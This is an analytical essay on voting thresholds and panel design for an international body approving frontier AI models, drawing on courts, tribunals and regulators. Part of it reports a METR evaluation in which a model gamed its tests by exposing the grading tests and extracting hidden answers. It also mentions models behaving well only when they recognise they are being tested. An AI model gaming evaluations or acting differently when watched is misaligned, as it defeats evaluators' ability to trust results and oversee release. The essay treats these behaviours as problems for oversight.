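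In practice the committee decided most matters unanimously. The voting rules could still have influenced those decisions, because a member that knows it would lose a vote has a reason to settle beforehand. So nobody can judge how well the rules worked from the formal votes alone.

The other members accepted these terms partly because they had little choice. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They also obtained a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the United States at 40% of the votes, no matter how much it used the system.

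Intelsat's 1973 rules also limited the power of large members. Its board could decide matters of substance with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three members. A member with 40% of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three others to block a decision. Similarly, in the Council of the European Union, at least four states must oppose a law to block it, so the three largest cannot do so by themselves. A joint body could give the leading AI states large shares of the vote and use a rule like this to stop any one of them from blocking a decision alone.

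The sixty-day rule would be riskier to copy. Intelsat's members wanted to get satellites into orbit, so it made sense to lower the voting threshold when they were deadlocked. If an AI body applied the same rule to releases, a developer whose model had worried many evaluators could wait two months for an easier vote. The rule would be better suited to motions to pause a training run or tighten a limit, where delay itself may be dangerous.

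### Weights and vetoes at the IMF and ITER

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, bases most of each member's votes on a quota, which it sets using a formula that measures the member's economy. According to Forethought's overview, changing the quotas or amending the IMF's rules requires 85% of the votes. The United States is the only country with enough votes, more than 15%, to block such a change alone.

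The members' shares are therefore hard to update, because the states that have too many votes can help block a correction. This would be a bigger problem for an AI council, because a state's position in AI could change within a year or two, while its share of the world economy usually changes slowly. If a charter based its weights on computing power in 2026, they might be badly out of date by 2030, and the state with the most to lose from new weights might be able to veto them.

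ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is a more encouraging case because its members include the United States, China and Russia. Votes are weighted by contribution, so the European Union has 45.6% and the six other members have 9.1% each. Under a simple majority of these votes, the European Union would need only one partner to win, while all six other members would have to vote together to outvote it.

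The United States and China have both joined ITER, the fusion research project, where another member has five times as many votes as either of them. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, its choice of Director-General, new members and amendments, so both countries have a veto over the most important decisions. Fusion research also poses much less of a threat to either of them than a rival's frontier model would.

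### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, adapts Intelsat's rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the organisation's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

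His project would build AGI through one or more contracted companies, and its members would ban frontier training outside it. The project would be both a developer and a joint body, but its members would still have to vote on whether a model was ready for release.

Voting power would follow ownership of the project.

| Owners | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea | 15% in total |
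| Countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models | 10% in total |
| Later members, including companies, which would have no votes | 23% in total |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights and choosing its values and goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

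MacAskill's reasons are mostly about feasibility. He thinks the United States would probably dominate AI without an international project, so it will join only if it keeps control of most decisions. Its partners would have real influence over the few most important decisions, and committee deliberations would not hold up daily work. He acknowledges that the arrangement would be unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control.

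The partners' influence depends on who buys the last 23% of the shares. A major decision needs two-thirds of the vote. If countries buy the whole 23% and every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% and needs nearly 15 more percentage points. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so the nine founders could narrowly pass a decision if they all agreed. But if companies buy the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares carry votes, and the American share of the vote rises to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

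In that case, the requirement for six founders would be the only voting rule restraining the United States on major decisions. MacAskill includes it in his summary, but his draft treaty text mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States might be able to deploy a model over the objections of every other member. A charter could avoid this by fixing the American share of votes, rather than its share of ownership, and by writing the founders' requirement into the treaty.

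The plan protects the partners better against a release than against a model already in use. Four founders could block a model's release, but they could not vote to withdraw it later, because both ordinary and major decisions need American votes. MacAskill would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the project's data centres, and split the encrypted model weights among them. These measures might let partners stop a model they could not vote to withdraw, though he concedes that the United States might not accept the switches.

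MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but China could buy shares. Even if it bought the entire 23%, it could not block a major decision alone. The founders are all American allies or close partners, so the plan fits the prediction that similar states will accept lower thresholds. But it gives a rival little reason to join, and it does not solve the problem that led Scher and colleagues to give the United States and China a veto each.

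### Weighting the nine-member panel

Suppose a charter gives State A 45% of the panel's votes, State B 25% and the international members 30%. Each group has three evaluators, who divide its share equally. In the standard split, State A's three evaluators and two of the international members vote to approve. Approval gets 65% of the votes (45% plus 20%), which is enough for a simple majority but just short of two-thirds.

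The weights favour State A's models as well as its evaluators' votes. Suppose the model comes from State B instead. State B's three evaluators and two international members vote to approve, while State A's three evaluators and one international member vote to block. The count is still five to four for approval, but approval receives only 45% of the weighted vote, so the model fails even under a simple majority.

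The threshold determines which groups can block by themselves, as long as their evaluators vote together.

| Approval needs | Groups that can block alone |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | None |
| Two-thirds | State A |
| 75% | State A and the international members |
| 80% | All three |

A two-thirds rule would therefore give State A a veto, while State B would need the help of at least one international member to block a decision. State B might accept this in exchange for something else, but it would not see the rule as a neutral safeguard.

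Under Intelsat's formula, by contrast, State A's 45% would mean that approval needed 57.5% of the votes at first and 53.5% after sixty days. State B and the three international members, with 55% together, could approve a model over State A's objection only after the first sixty days. State A would need more than 45.75% of the votes for a permanent veto. The United States, with 61%, was well above that level.

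Weighted votes make more sense in a council than on a panel of evaluators. A government that pays for much of the system, or whose companies bear most of its restrictions, has a reason to ask for more influence over the rules, but its evaluators are no better placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. Under these weights, one evaluator from State A counts as much as 1.8 from State B, even if they all ran the same tests. If a large state will join only with extra votes, the drafters could give it those votes in the council and give each evaluator on the panel one vote.

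## The case for mixed panels of national and international members

Even if each evaluator has one vote, the drafters must decide whose evaluators sit on the panel. A panel drawn only from State A and State B would tie whenever the two sides disagreed. A panel without national members would avoid those ties, but neither government would have an evaluator it trusted on the panel. Supporters of a mixed panel hope that national evaluators will make its decisions credible at home and that international evaluators will settle cases where the two states disagree.

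In *Making the Case for a Hybrid Chamber at the ICC Part II*, the lawyers Donat Cattin and Greer propose a similar design for the International Criminal Court. The court would create trial chambers with two of its own judges and a third, appointed for the case, from the country where the crimes took place. They expect a national judge to know the language and the country, and to show respect for its sovereignty, which might persuade more states to cooperate. But they concede that such a judge might be biased for or against the defendant, or look biased even after a well-reasoned ruling.

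An AI panel would have a similar reason to include national members. A national evaluator who has watched the tests can tell a suspicious government that nobody rigged them, and the government has more reason to believe its own expert than a foreign one. But the national judge in Donat Cattin and Greer's chamber has only one of the three votes. National evaluators have six votes on the nine-member AI panel, so the voting threshold matters much more there.

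### Why protecting every group takes seven votes

Suppose a panel has n members and a motion needs k votes to pass. If a group of g members all vote against it, at most n − g votes remain. The motion cannot pass without that group if k is larger than n − g. The smallest group leaves the most votes behind, so a threshold high enough to protect it protects every other group as well. Every group must supply at least one vote if, and only if,

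k > n − s

where s is the size of the smallest group. On the nine-member panel, n is 9 and s is 3, so the threshold must be above six. Six votes are not enough because two groups can supply them without the third.

A small group raises this threshold towards unanimity. If the panel had three evaluators from each state and only one international member, all seven would have to agree. Drafters who want to protect every group therefore have a reason to keep the groups about the same size.

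A much lower threshold is enough to stop any one group from deciding alone. It only has to exceed the size of the largest group, so a simple majority of five is more than sufficient. The table shows what happens at different thresholds when all three of State A's evaluators support a motion and all three of State B's oppose it.

| Votes needed | International votes that State A needs | Could the two states pass a motion without any international vote? |
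|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two | Yes |
| 6 | Three | Yes |
| 7 or more | Impossible to pass | No |

The three international members can settle a dispute between the states if the threshold is five or six votes, but not if it is seven, even if all three agree. Giving them the deciding votes means that they will sometimes help one state outvote the other, which the consent rule was meant to prevent.

A rule that requires a vote from every group gives each group a veto if its members vote together, but this is weaker than a formal veto. A formal veto lets a government ignore its own experts, but under the seven-vote rule the government cannot block a model if one of its three evaluators joins the other six members in approving it. Suppose State B tells its evaluators to vote against a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving it anyway. The chance that at least one approves it is then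 49%. If they always obey, the rule works exactly like a formal veto.

A concurrent majority of two votes in each group would be harder to reach in this case, because two of State B's evaluators would have to disobey, and the chance of that is only about 10%. But a concurrent majority can approve a model with six votes, two from each group, which is one too few under the seven-vote rule. The seven-vote rule therefore suits a panel in which one group might be united against a motion. If every group is likely to have a single dissenter, a concurrent majority is more suitable.

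### The Cambodian chambers

The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC) used a rule like this for more than a decade. The United Nations and Cambodia agreed in 2003 to create the court, which tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge. The UN wanted most of the judges in each chamber to be international, but it gave way to Cambodia's demand for a Cambodian majority, according to Just Security's *The ECCC Begins Winding Down*. UN member states introduced a supermajority rule during the negotiations so that the Cambodian judges could not decide alone.

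| Chamber | Cambodian judges | International judges | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Trial | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Trial | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Supreme Court | 4 | 3 | 5 of 7 |

In each chamber, the threshold was the lowest that required votes from both Cambodian and international judges. A chamber of five with two international judges needed four votes for a decision, and the Supreme Court Chamber needed five. The Cambodian judges therefore needed at least one international vote, while the international judges, who were fewer, needed at least two Cambodian votes.

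The court also had two prosecutors and two investigating judges, one Cambodian and one international in each pair. When a pair disagreed, either member could take the dispute to the Pre-Trial Chamber. The investigation or prosecution went ahead unless four of the chamber's judges voted to stop it, so the two international judges could keep a case going by themselves.

This default worked at first. In November 2008 the international prosecutor wanted to investigate new suspects and the Cambodian prosecutor objected. The Pre-Trial Chamber failed to reach four votes in August 2009, so the investigation began, as the ECCC's *Decision on International Co-Prosecutors’ Immediate Appeal of the Trial Chamber’s Effective Termination* (2020) recounts. The supermajority requirement did not prevent convictions either, as three Khmer Rouge leaders ended up with life sentences in the court's first two cases.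 Each sentence needed at least two Cambodian votes and at least one international vote, whether the Trial Chamber or the Supreme Court Chamber imposed it.

The later cases threatened people closer to the government. Several of the new suspects still had ties to it, according to the Center for Justice & Accountability, which Just Security cites. Prime Minister Hun Sen opposed any prosecutions beyond the first two cases. An international investigating judge, Siegfried Blunk, resigned in 2011 after Cambodian officials said the new cases would not be allowed. His successor, Laurent Kasper-Ansermet, resigned the next year, complaining that a hostile environment had severely impeded his work.

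### Two orders about one suspect

Case 004/2 concerned Ao An, a Khmer Rouge official accused of genocide and crimes against humanity. On 16 August 2018 the Cambodian investigating judge dismissed the case, and the international investigating judge sent it to trial. The court's rules had no procedure for two opposite orders about the same person.

The Pre-Trial Chamber ruled on both orders in December 2019. All five judges agreed that issuing two conflicting orders had been illegal, but they split by nationality over which order was valid. Three upheld the dismissal and two upheld the indictment, as the prosecutors explained in a statement (ECCC, 2019), so neither order had the four votes needed to overturn the other. Scheffer (2020), in *Case 004/2 Involving AO An*, described the ruling as the culmination of a long conflict between the court's national and international members over whom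 it could try.

The international prosecutor and the two international judges believed that the default now applied and that Ao An should go to trial, but someone had to send the case file to the Trial Chamber. On 28 January 2020, one of the Pre-Trial Chamber's clerks told the court's archive to notify the Trial Chamber, and another told it to archive the case. The court's administrators asked the judges which instruction to follow and never got an answer.

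The Trial Chamber said it could not act without the file. Its Cambodian judges added that Ao An would never stand trial there. The Chamber returned the prosecutor's documents on 9 April.

The Supreme Court Chamber ended the case that August. It accepted that the default was meant to prevent a deadlock from stopping a case, but held that the default could not send one to trial without a valid indictment. Since all five Pre-Trial judges had found that the investigating judges acted illegally, neither of the two orders was valid. The Supreme Court Chamber also said that the Pre-Trial Chamber should have issued a valid order of its own. But that order would presumably have needed four votes, and the judges had just failed to reach four votes for either result.

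In Case 003, against the former navy commander Meas Muth, each of the five Pre-Trial judges had individually found the indictment valid, as the international prosecutor pointed out in an ECCC statement. But the Supreme Court Chamber held that their joint ruling had not found it valid, and terminated the case on 17 December 2021. Three days later, according to the ECCC, the two investigating judges unanimously ordered the file archived, despite their many earlier disagreements.

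Case 004, against Yim Tith, followed the same course. The investigating judges issued opposite orders in June 2019, the Pre-Trial Chamber deadlocked in September 2021, and the Supreme Court Chamber terminated the case on 28 December. The ECCC's *Decision on International Co-Prosecutor’s Appeal of the Pre-Trial Chamber’s Failure* (2021) refers to "the same deadlock" across the cases. In the related case against Im Chaem, the investigating judges had agreed to dismiss the charges, and the international prosecutor's appeal failed when the Pre-Trial Chamber again lacked a supermajority. None of the four suspects stood trial.

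### How far the voting rule was to blame

Just Security attributes the failure to the Cambodian majority and the supermajority rule. The Pre-Trial Chamber's votes fit that explanation well. With two international judges and a threshold of four votes, neither group could decide without support from the other, so the chamber could not resolve a dispute that divided its judges by nationality.

The Supreme Court Chamber's votes fit it less well. The chamber needed five votes to terminate a case, so at least one of its three international judges had to agree. In Cases 003 and 004, only one international judge, Maureen Harding Clark, dissented, so the other two joined the four Cambodians. Clark wanted to quash the Pre-Trial Chamber's decisions, but she agreed that the cases had to end. She found that the court's founding documents provided for a default that would send a case to trial, but that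 entrenched differences between the national and international sides had made it unworkable. According to the ECCC, she thought it would be futile to send Case 004 back to the same judges.

Under a simple majority rule, the three Cambodian judges would have won every vote in the Pre-Trial Chamber, so the prosecutions would still have failed. Under the UN's original proposal, which combined a simple majority rule with a majority of international judges, the cases would probably have reached trial, if Cambodia had still agreed to host the court. Even if the default had sent the cases to trial, a conviction would have needed the votes of two Cambodian judges in the Trial Chamber, and the Cambodian judges there had already ruled out a trial.

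The experience shows the risk of relying on a default when the officials who carry it out may be divided in the same way as the voters. A joint body's rules might keep a model blocked after a deadlock, but if State A's staff run the permit system, State B will want to know what stops them from issuing a permit anyway.

The three-to-two splits do not prove that the Cambodian judges followed orders, because they might have honestly believed that the suspects were too junior for a court created to try senior leaders and those most responsible. The government's public opposition makes pressure quite likely, but a panel's drafters need evidence from more than one court, including one where governments have been less open about the results they want.

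### Whether judges favour their own states

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, publishes how each judge voted, so researchers can check whether judges side with their own countries. The court has fifteen permanent judges, and a state that has no judge of its own nationality can appoint one for its case.

Earlier studies had reached no clear answer on whether judges at the International Court of Justice are biased. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) tested this statistically and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) looked at cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states. Judges also favoured states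 with the same majority language as their own.

These results are hard to dismiss, but they do not show why judges vote this way. A government that can appoint a judge for one case will probably look for someone who already agrees with its legal position, and that judge could vote for the government sincerely. Other judges may fear for their careers or find arguments from their own legal tradition easier to accept. Estimates of the size of the bias also deserve some caution, because there are few cases and votes in the same case are not independent.

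The preference for similar states suggests that an international member of a mixed panel may lean towards one side without coming from either. China might not see an evaluator from a rich, English-speaking ally of the United States as neutral, even if nobody in Washington had ever contacted the evaluator.

National bias is also less dangerous at the ICJ than it would be on an AI panel. If two states each have one judge on a bench of fifteen or more, their biased votes tend to cancel out and the other judges decide. On the nine-member panel, national evaluators hold six of the nine votes.

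Suppose a company in State A wants to release a model. State A's evaluators will vote to approve it and State B's will vote to block it, whether or not it is safe. The three international members judge independently, and each approves a safe model 80% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, as in the earlier example.

| Votes needed | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
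| 5 | 90% | 22% |
| 6 | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

If governments determine the six national evaluators' votes in advance, those votes add no information about the model, even if the evaluators are excellent scientists. The nine-member panel is then effectively a three-member panel. If all nine evaluators had judged independently at those rates, a threshold of five would have approved about 98% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones.

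Partial independence would help. If each of State B's evaluators had a 20% chance of approving a safe model, and nothing else changed, the seven-vote rule would approve 29% of safe models instead of none. That is still far below the 74% that nine independent evaluators would approve under the same threshold. Bias could be weaker among software testers than among judges, but a panel designed on that assumption would fail badly if it were wrong.

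### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has the same composition as the nine-member example. It dates from 1981, when the two governments settled the hostage crisis. Each government appoints three members, and those six choose the other three. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses. The tribunal decides by majority, usually in chambers of three with one Iranian appointee, one American appointee and a neutral chair.

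If both appointees always support their governments, the chair of such a chamber decides which side wins but still needs a second vote for the exact award. An American appointee who wants ten million dollars for a claimant might accept four million if the chair would otherwise join the Iranian member in awarding nothing. Because an award needs a majority, the chair has a reason to compromise and the national members have a reason to keep negotiating.

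An AI panel could bargain in a similar way over conditions. Two international evaluators might refuse to support a general release, then join State A's three evaluators in voting to release the model to a few hundred customers. Such a compromise is less attractive if the model is dangerous even under a limited release. Awarding half of a disputed sum is sensible when the amount is uncertain, but halving the number of users may not make a model any safer if it can copy itself out of a company's servers.

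The tribunal also shows that two hostile states can accept a majority rule, at least for some disputes. But the two states had arranged for payment in advance. Successful American claimants were paid from a billion-dollar account funded with Iran's frozen assets, so they did not need Iran's goodwill to collect after it lost. The claims mostly concerned past events and sums of money, and no single ruling threatened either country's security.

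A joint body has no obvious equivalent of that account. The closest may be MacAskill's proposal to split encrypted model weights among several countries. A state that lacked some of the pieces could not run a blocked model, so a vote against release would have some force even after the losing government stopped cooperating. Without such an arrangement, the tribunal's record is weak evidence that the United States or China would obey a panel that had just blocked a leading model.

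Neutral members also need protection from the states they vote against. In 1984 two of the tribunal's Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, and Iran later replaced them. Subtler pressure seems more likely on an AI panel. If three people hold the deciding votes on products worth billions of dollars, governments and companies will both try to influence them.

### The Seabed Authority's chambers

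The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, uses separate chambers rather than one threshold high enough to protect every group. Forethought calls this cameralism, which means grouping states with similar interests into bodies that must each approve a decision. Organisations that manage trade in a commodity have often used a related rule in which exporters and importers vote separately.

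The Authority's thirty-six-member Council has four chambers: large consumers of the relevant minerals, large investors in seabed mining, large exporters, and developing states. Forethought's overview summarises the rule as requiring two-thirds of the Council plus a majority in each chamber. The 1994 agreement that set up the chambers is somewhat looser, because a decision with two-thirds support fails only if a majority in any chamber opposes it.

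That small difference would matter on the nine-member panel. Suppose one of State B's evaluators approves a model, another votes to block it and the third abstains. A concurrent-majority rule would keep the model blocked because it lacks a majority in State B's group. Under the Seabed Authority's rule, the model could still pass with enough votes elsewhere, because no majority in the group opposes it. Evaluators who did not want to endorse a rival's model could abstain and let it through, much as they could keep quiet under consensus.

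The chambers also mean that three of the thirty-six members can be enough to block a decision, because three of the chambers have only four seats each. This protects states with large investments, which would otherwise be a small minority. It also helps states that want to delay a decision until they get something in return.

The United States never joined the Authority. Forethought tentatively attributes this to the other states' refusal to adopt weighted voting. Voting was part of the dispute, but probably not all of it, because the Reagan administration also rejected the original 1982 terms over their mining rules. The 1994 agreement changed many of those rules and reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy, in a chamber where it would need only two partners to block a decision. The Clinton administration signed that agreement, but the Senate has never consented to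 it.

An AI treaty could face the same problem. American negotiators might write a concurrent majority rule that satisfies them, only for the Senate to reject it because it gives foreign officials a say over American companies. A formal veto is easier to explain to a legislature than a chamber rule that protects a country only if enough of its partners vote with it.

### Loosening the tie to home governments

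If bloc voting is the main threat to a mixed panel, the drafters could try to make national evaluators less dependent on the states that sent them by changing how they are appointed, how long they serve, who pays them and whether their votes are secret. There is little direct evidence that any of these measures reduces national bias, so the case for them rests mostly on making it safer for evaluators to vote against their own states.

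How members are appointed probably matters most, because a government that picks only loyal people has no need to pressure them later. Each state could nominate six qualified evaluators and let the other choose three of them. State B would then avoid State A's most partisan nominees, but it might also choose the least able, so an independent committee would have to check that all six were competent.

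Choosing the international members may be harder than choosing the national ones. If both states must approve each of them, either can keep the seats empty. The United States similarly blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear cases. On the nine-member panel, empty international seats would leave six national evaluators who could tie or block each other indefinitely. The Claims Tribunal's outside appointing authority avoids this, but both states have to trust whoever holds that power.

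A long, non-renewable term removes one obvious source of pressure on evaluators, because they cannot seek reappointment. The European Court of Human Rights adopted single nine-year terms in 2010. ICJ judges also serve for nine years, but they can seek re-election, for which they usually need their own government's support. AI evaluators might be harder to insulate than judges on either court. Judges often reach an international court near the end of their careers, while a good machine-learning researcher could be thirty-five and expect to return to a laboratory or government institute at home. An evaluator's technical skills could also become outdated during a nine-year term.

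Paying all evaluators from the joint body's budget would stop a government from cutting off the salary of someone who voted against its wishes. Yet the UN already pays the permanent judges of the ICJ, and Posner and de Figueiredo still found that they strongly favor their home states. This suggests independent pay is not enough by itself, although it is little guide to how much worse the bias would be without it. Some evaluators may have a more serious fear of losing their careers at home, which a pension and help finding work abroad would address, but nothing in a charter could protect relatives who remained there.

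A secret ballot is the easiest of these measures to adopt. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment without dissents, so a government cannot easily tell whether its judge supported the ruling. Secrecy would be less complete on a nine-member panel. If State B ordered its three evaluators to block a model and the model still passed under the seven-vote rule, the government would know that at least one of them had disobeyed. It would not know which one, unless the evaluators' questions during testing had revealed how they would vote.

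The body could publish whether the motion passed but withhold the tally. That would hide whether one evaluator or all three had voted against their state's position. But it would also hide a pattern in which State A's evaluators approved every model from State A's companies, which is the kind of evidence researchers used to detect bias at the ICJ. One compromise is to release individual votes after ten or fifteen years, when most of the evaluators have left the panel. Later drafters could then measure any bias, though too late to help anyone who had relied on the panel's decisions.

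## How technical evaluators differ from judges

Voting records can show that evaluators side with their governments, but not who was right about a model. Another test can often show that, which is the main reason to let rules of evidence settle most splits and to vote only as a last resort. If the nine-member panel divided five to four, the four who wanted to block the model would have to say what they had found, and the panel would check it before counting votes.

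*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever decides on a frontier model should set out the claims, arguments and evidence for its safety, and list what they do not understand about it and whether that matters. If other sources contradict the safety case, the decision-maker has to explain why. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and found it workable in both cases. The researchers ran these exercises themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work for a panel of rivals.

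### What evaluators can do that courts cannot

A court normally has to give a final answer based on the evidence the parties present. If that evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Cases are also hard to reopen. The International Court of Justice revises a judgment only if a party discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the court knew at the time, and only within ten years of the judgment.

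Technical evaluators have more options than judges. They can report a 15% chance that a model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, without having to call the model safe or unsafe. If they think another month of testing would change that estimate a lot, they can ask for more time. Anyone with access to the model can also repeat their tests, whereas a court cannot rerun a crime.

Later events can also prove evaluators wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives each of twenty released models a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. About one should do so, and if five do, the estimates were probably too low. Governments could use such a record to decide whose estimates to trust. But the record would not show what blocked models would have done, so an evaluator who was always too cautious might appear to have made no mistakes.

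Judges have one advantage over technical evaluators, which is that they usually work from a legal text that defines a violation. No agreed text sets how much danger is too much, and evaluators have no special authority to decide that, however good their tests are.

Evaluators are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they would probably run many of the same tests, through access that the developer provides. If a model behaves well because it recognises that someone is testing it, all nine evaluators see the same clean result, and their unanimous vote is wrong for the same reason. Raising the number of votes needed does little to prevent an error that every voter shares. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) complained in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that there were too few diverse and independent evaluators. Their list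 of outside organisations testing for such risks, which they did not claim was complete, had six names.

### Three readings of one model

A panel can split over method even when everyone agrees on what the model did. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran into such a problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

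The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ in how they treat these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
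|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do.

Suppose a charter blocked any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. If State A's three evaluators counted cheating as failure, they would vote to approve Sol. If State B's three evaluators counted it as success and the three international members excluded attempts that involved cheating, all six would vote to block the model. With a limit of 100 hours, the international members would vote to approve, and Sol would pass by six to three.

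Someone who saw only the vote count might attribute the outcome to national loyalty, and might be partly right. An evaluator who wants a certain result can pick the scoring method that produces it and defend the choice on scientific grounds. The panel can prevent this by choosing the scoring method before the test, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

### What more testing could settle

Part of the gap between METR's readings comes from missing data. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the results for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, or write new long ones. It could also vary the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often a model cheats. The higher readings would look more plausible than the lowest if Sol solved the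 repaired tasks without cheating, and less plausible if it failed.

How to score a model that cheats also depends partly on what the evaluators are worried about. Someone who asks whether the model could do a research project unaided should count a stolen answer as a failure, but it may alarm someone who fears the model will escape its restrictions more than an honest success would. Testing can't settle which concern should take priority. Instead of combining both in one number, the panel could separately report how long the tasks were that the model completed honestly and how often it cheated.

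The remaining disagreement is about acceptable risk. Even if everyone agreed on the 71-hour figure, they could still disagree about whether to release the model. State B makes no scientific error by accepting less risk than State A. More testing cannot settle this disagreement, so the panel would have to vote on it or pass it to the governments.

METR kept its measurement separate from its judgement of risk. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though it treated the model as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. An earlier METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes separately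 from its finding of low risk.

A joint body could copy this way of reporting, but not the terms on which METR worked. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and METR needed its approval to publish the post on Sol. METR understood that the review was only about confidentiality, and says it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. China and the United States would be unlikely to accept each other's models on such terms.

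### Named dissents at the European Medicines Agency

Medicines regulators have long had to make decisions when experts disagree about test results. At the European Medicines Agency, a committee with one member from each EU state and up to five co-opted specialists gives an opinion on whether a medicine should go on sale. Under the agency's *Rules of Procedure* (2024), the committee tries for consensus first. If that fails, an opinion needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, whether or not they attend.

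The medicines committee has members from 27 states and five co-opted members, so a majority of all members is 17 votes out of 32. Two-thirds of the members, or 22, must be present or represented by proxy. If only 22 take part, 17 votes is 77% of them. In the September 2025 draft treaty, by contrast, six votes out of fifteen could change the limit on training runs. Members of the medicines committee also cannot abstain, except over a conflict of interest, and if a medicine does not get that majority, the opinion is negative.

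Dissenters must give their reasons in writing, and the agency publishes those reasons with the opinion. A specialist committee for advanced therapies, such as gene treatments, has a similar duty under *Article 8 Evaluation procedure* (2020). If it cannot reach a scientific consensus, it adopts the majority's position and records the other positions and their grounds in the draft it sends to the main committee.

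Written reasons would suit an AI panel because other evaluators can check them, which they can't do with a bare vote. But the medicines agency also names the dissenters, which conflicts with the secret ballot that would protect evaluators from their own governments. An AI panel could publish the reasons without the names. Colleagues on a panel of nine would often guess who wrote them, but a government would have less proof.

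A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination. A different member leads the new assessment, but it covers only the points the company raises and uses only the data that existed at the time of the first opinion. This makes it closer to an appeal than a new test. It can catch a mistake in reasoning, but it would not help much if the original data were misleading, as they might be for a model that behaves differently when tested.

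### Advisory votes at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to vote in public on some drugs but does not have to follow their votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency eventually did. Its actions matched 262 of the votes (88%).

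This does not prove that the advisers changed many decisions. As Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may have predicted what the agency was already going to do, or the agency may have arranged the committee to favour the answer it wanted. It could do that through its choice of temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the 1,315 participants in 88 meetings were temporary members. The agency's decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations somewhat more often than the permanent members' (87.5% against 80.7%), but chance could explain the difference.

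The agency departed from its advisers' votes mostly by approving drugs they had opposed. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs they had voted against, and had failed to approve only 5 of the 147 they had supported. Approvals came a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Many of the 20 came years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged, so not all of them overruled the experts.

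Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs, and in six of those cases they switched from opposing approval to supporting it. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often experts change their minds, and the agency probably brought back the drugs with the best new evidence. But these cases do show that a vote against a product can be provisional, unlike an acquittal.

Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the agency approved both before the results arrived. An AI panel's right to ask for another test would likewise have little effect if governments could release the model before the test was finished.

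The FDA has recently relied less on its advisers. It went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). Seven votes are a small sample, but the fall in meetings is clearer. STAT counted 14 advisory meetings across the agency in 2025, down from 38 the year before (*As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*).

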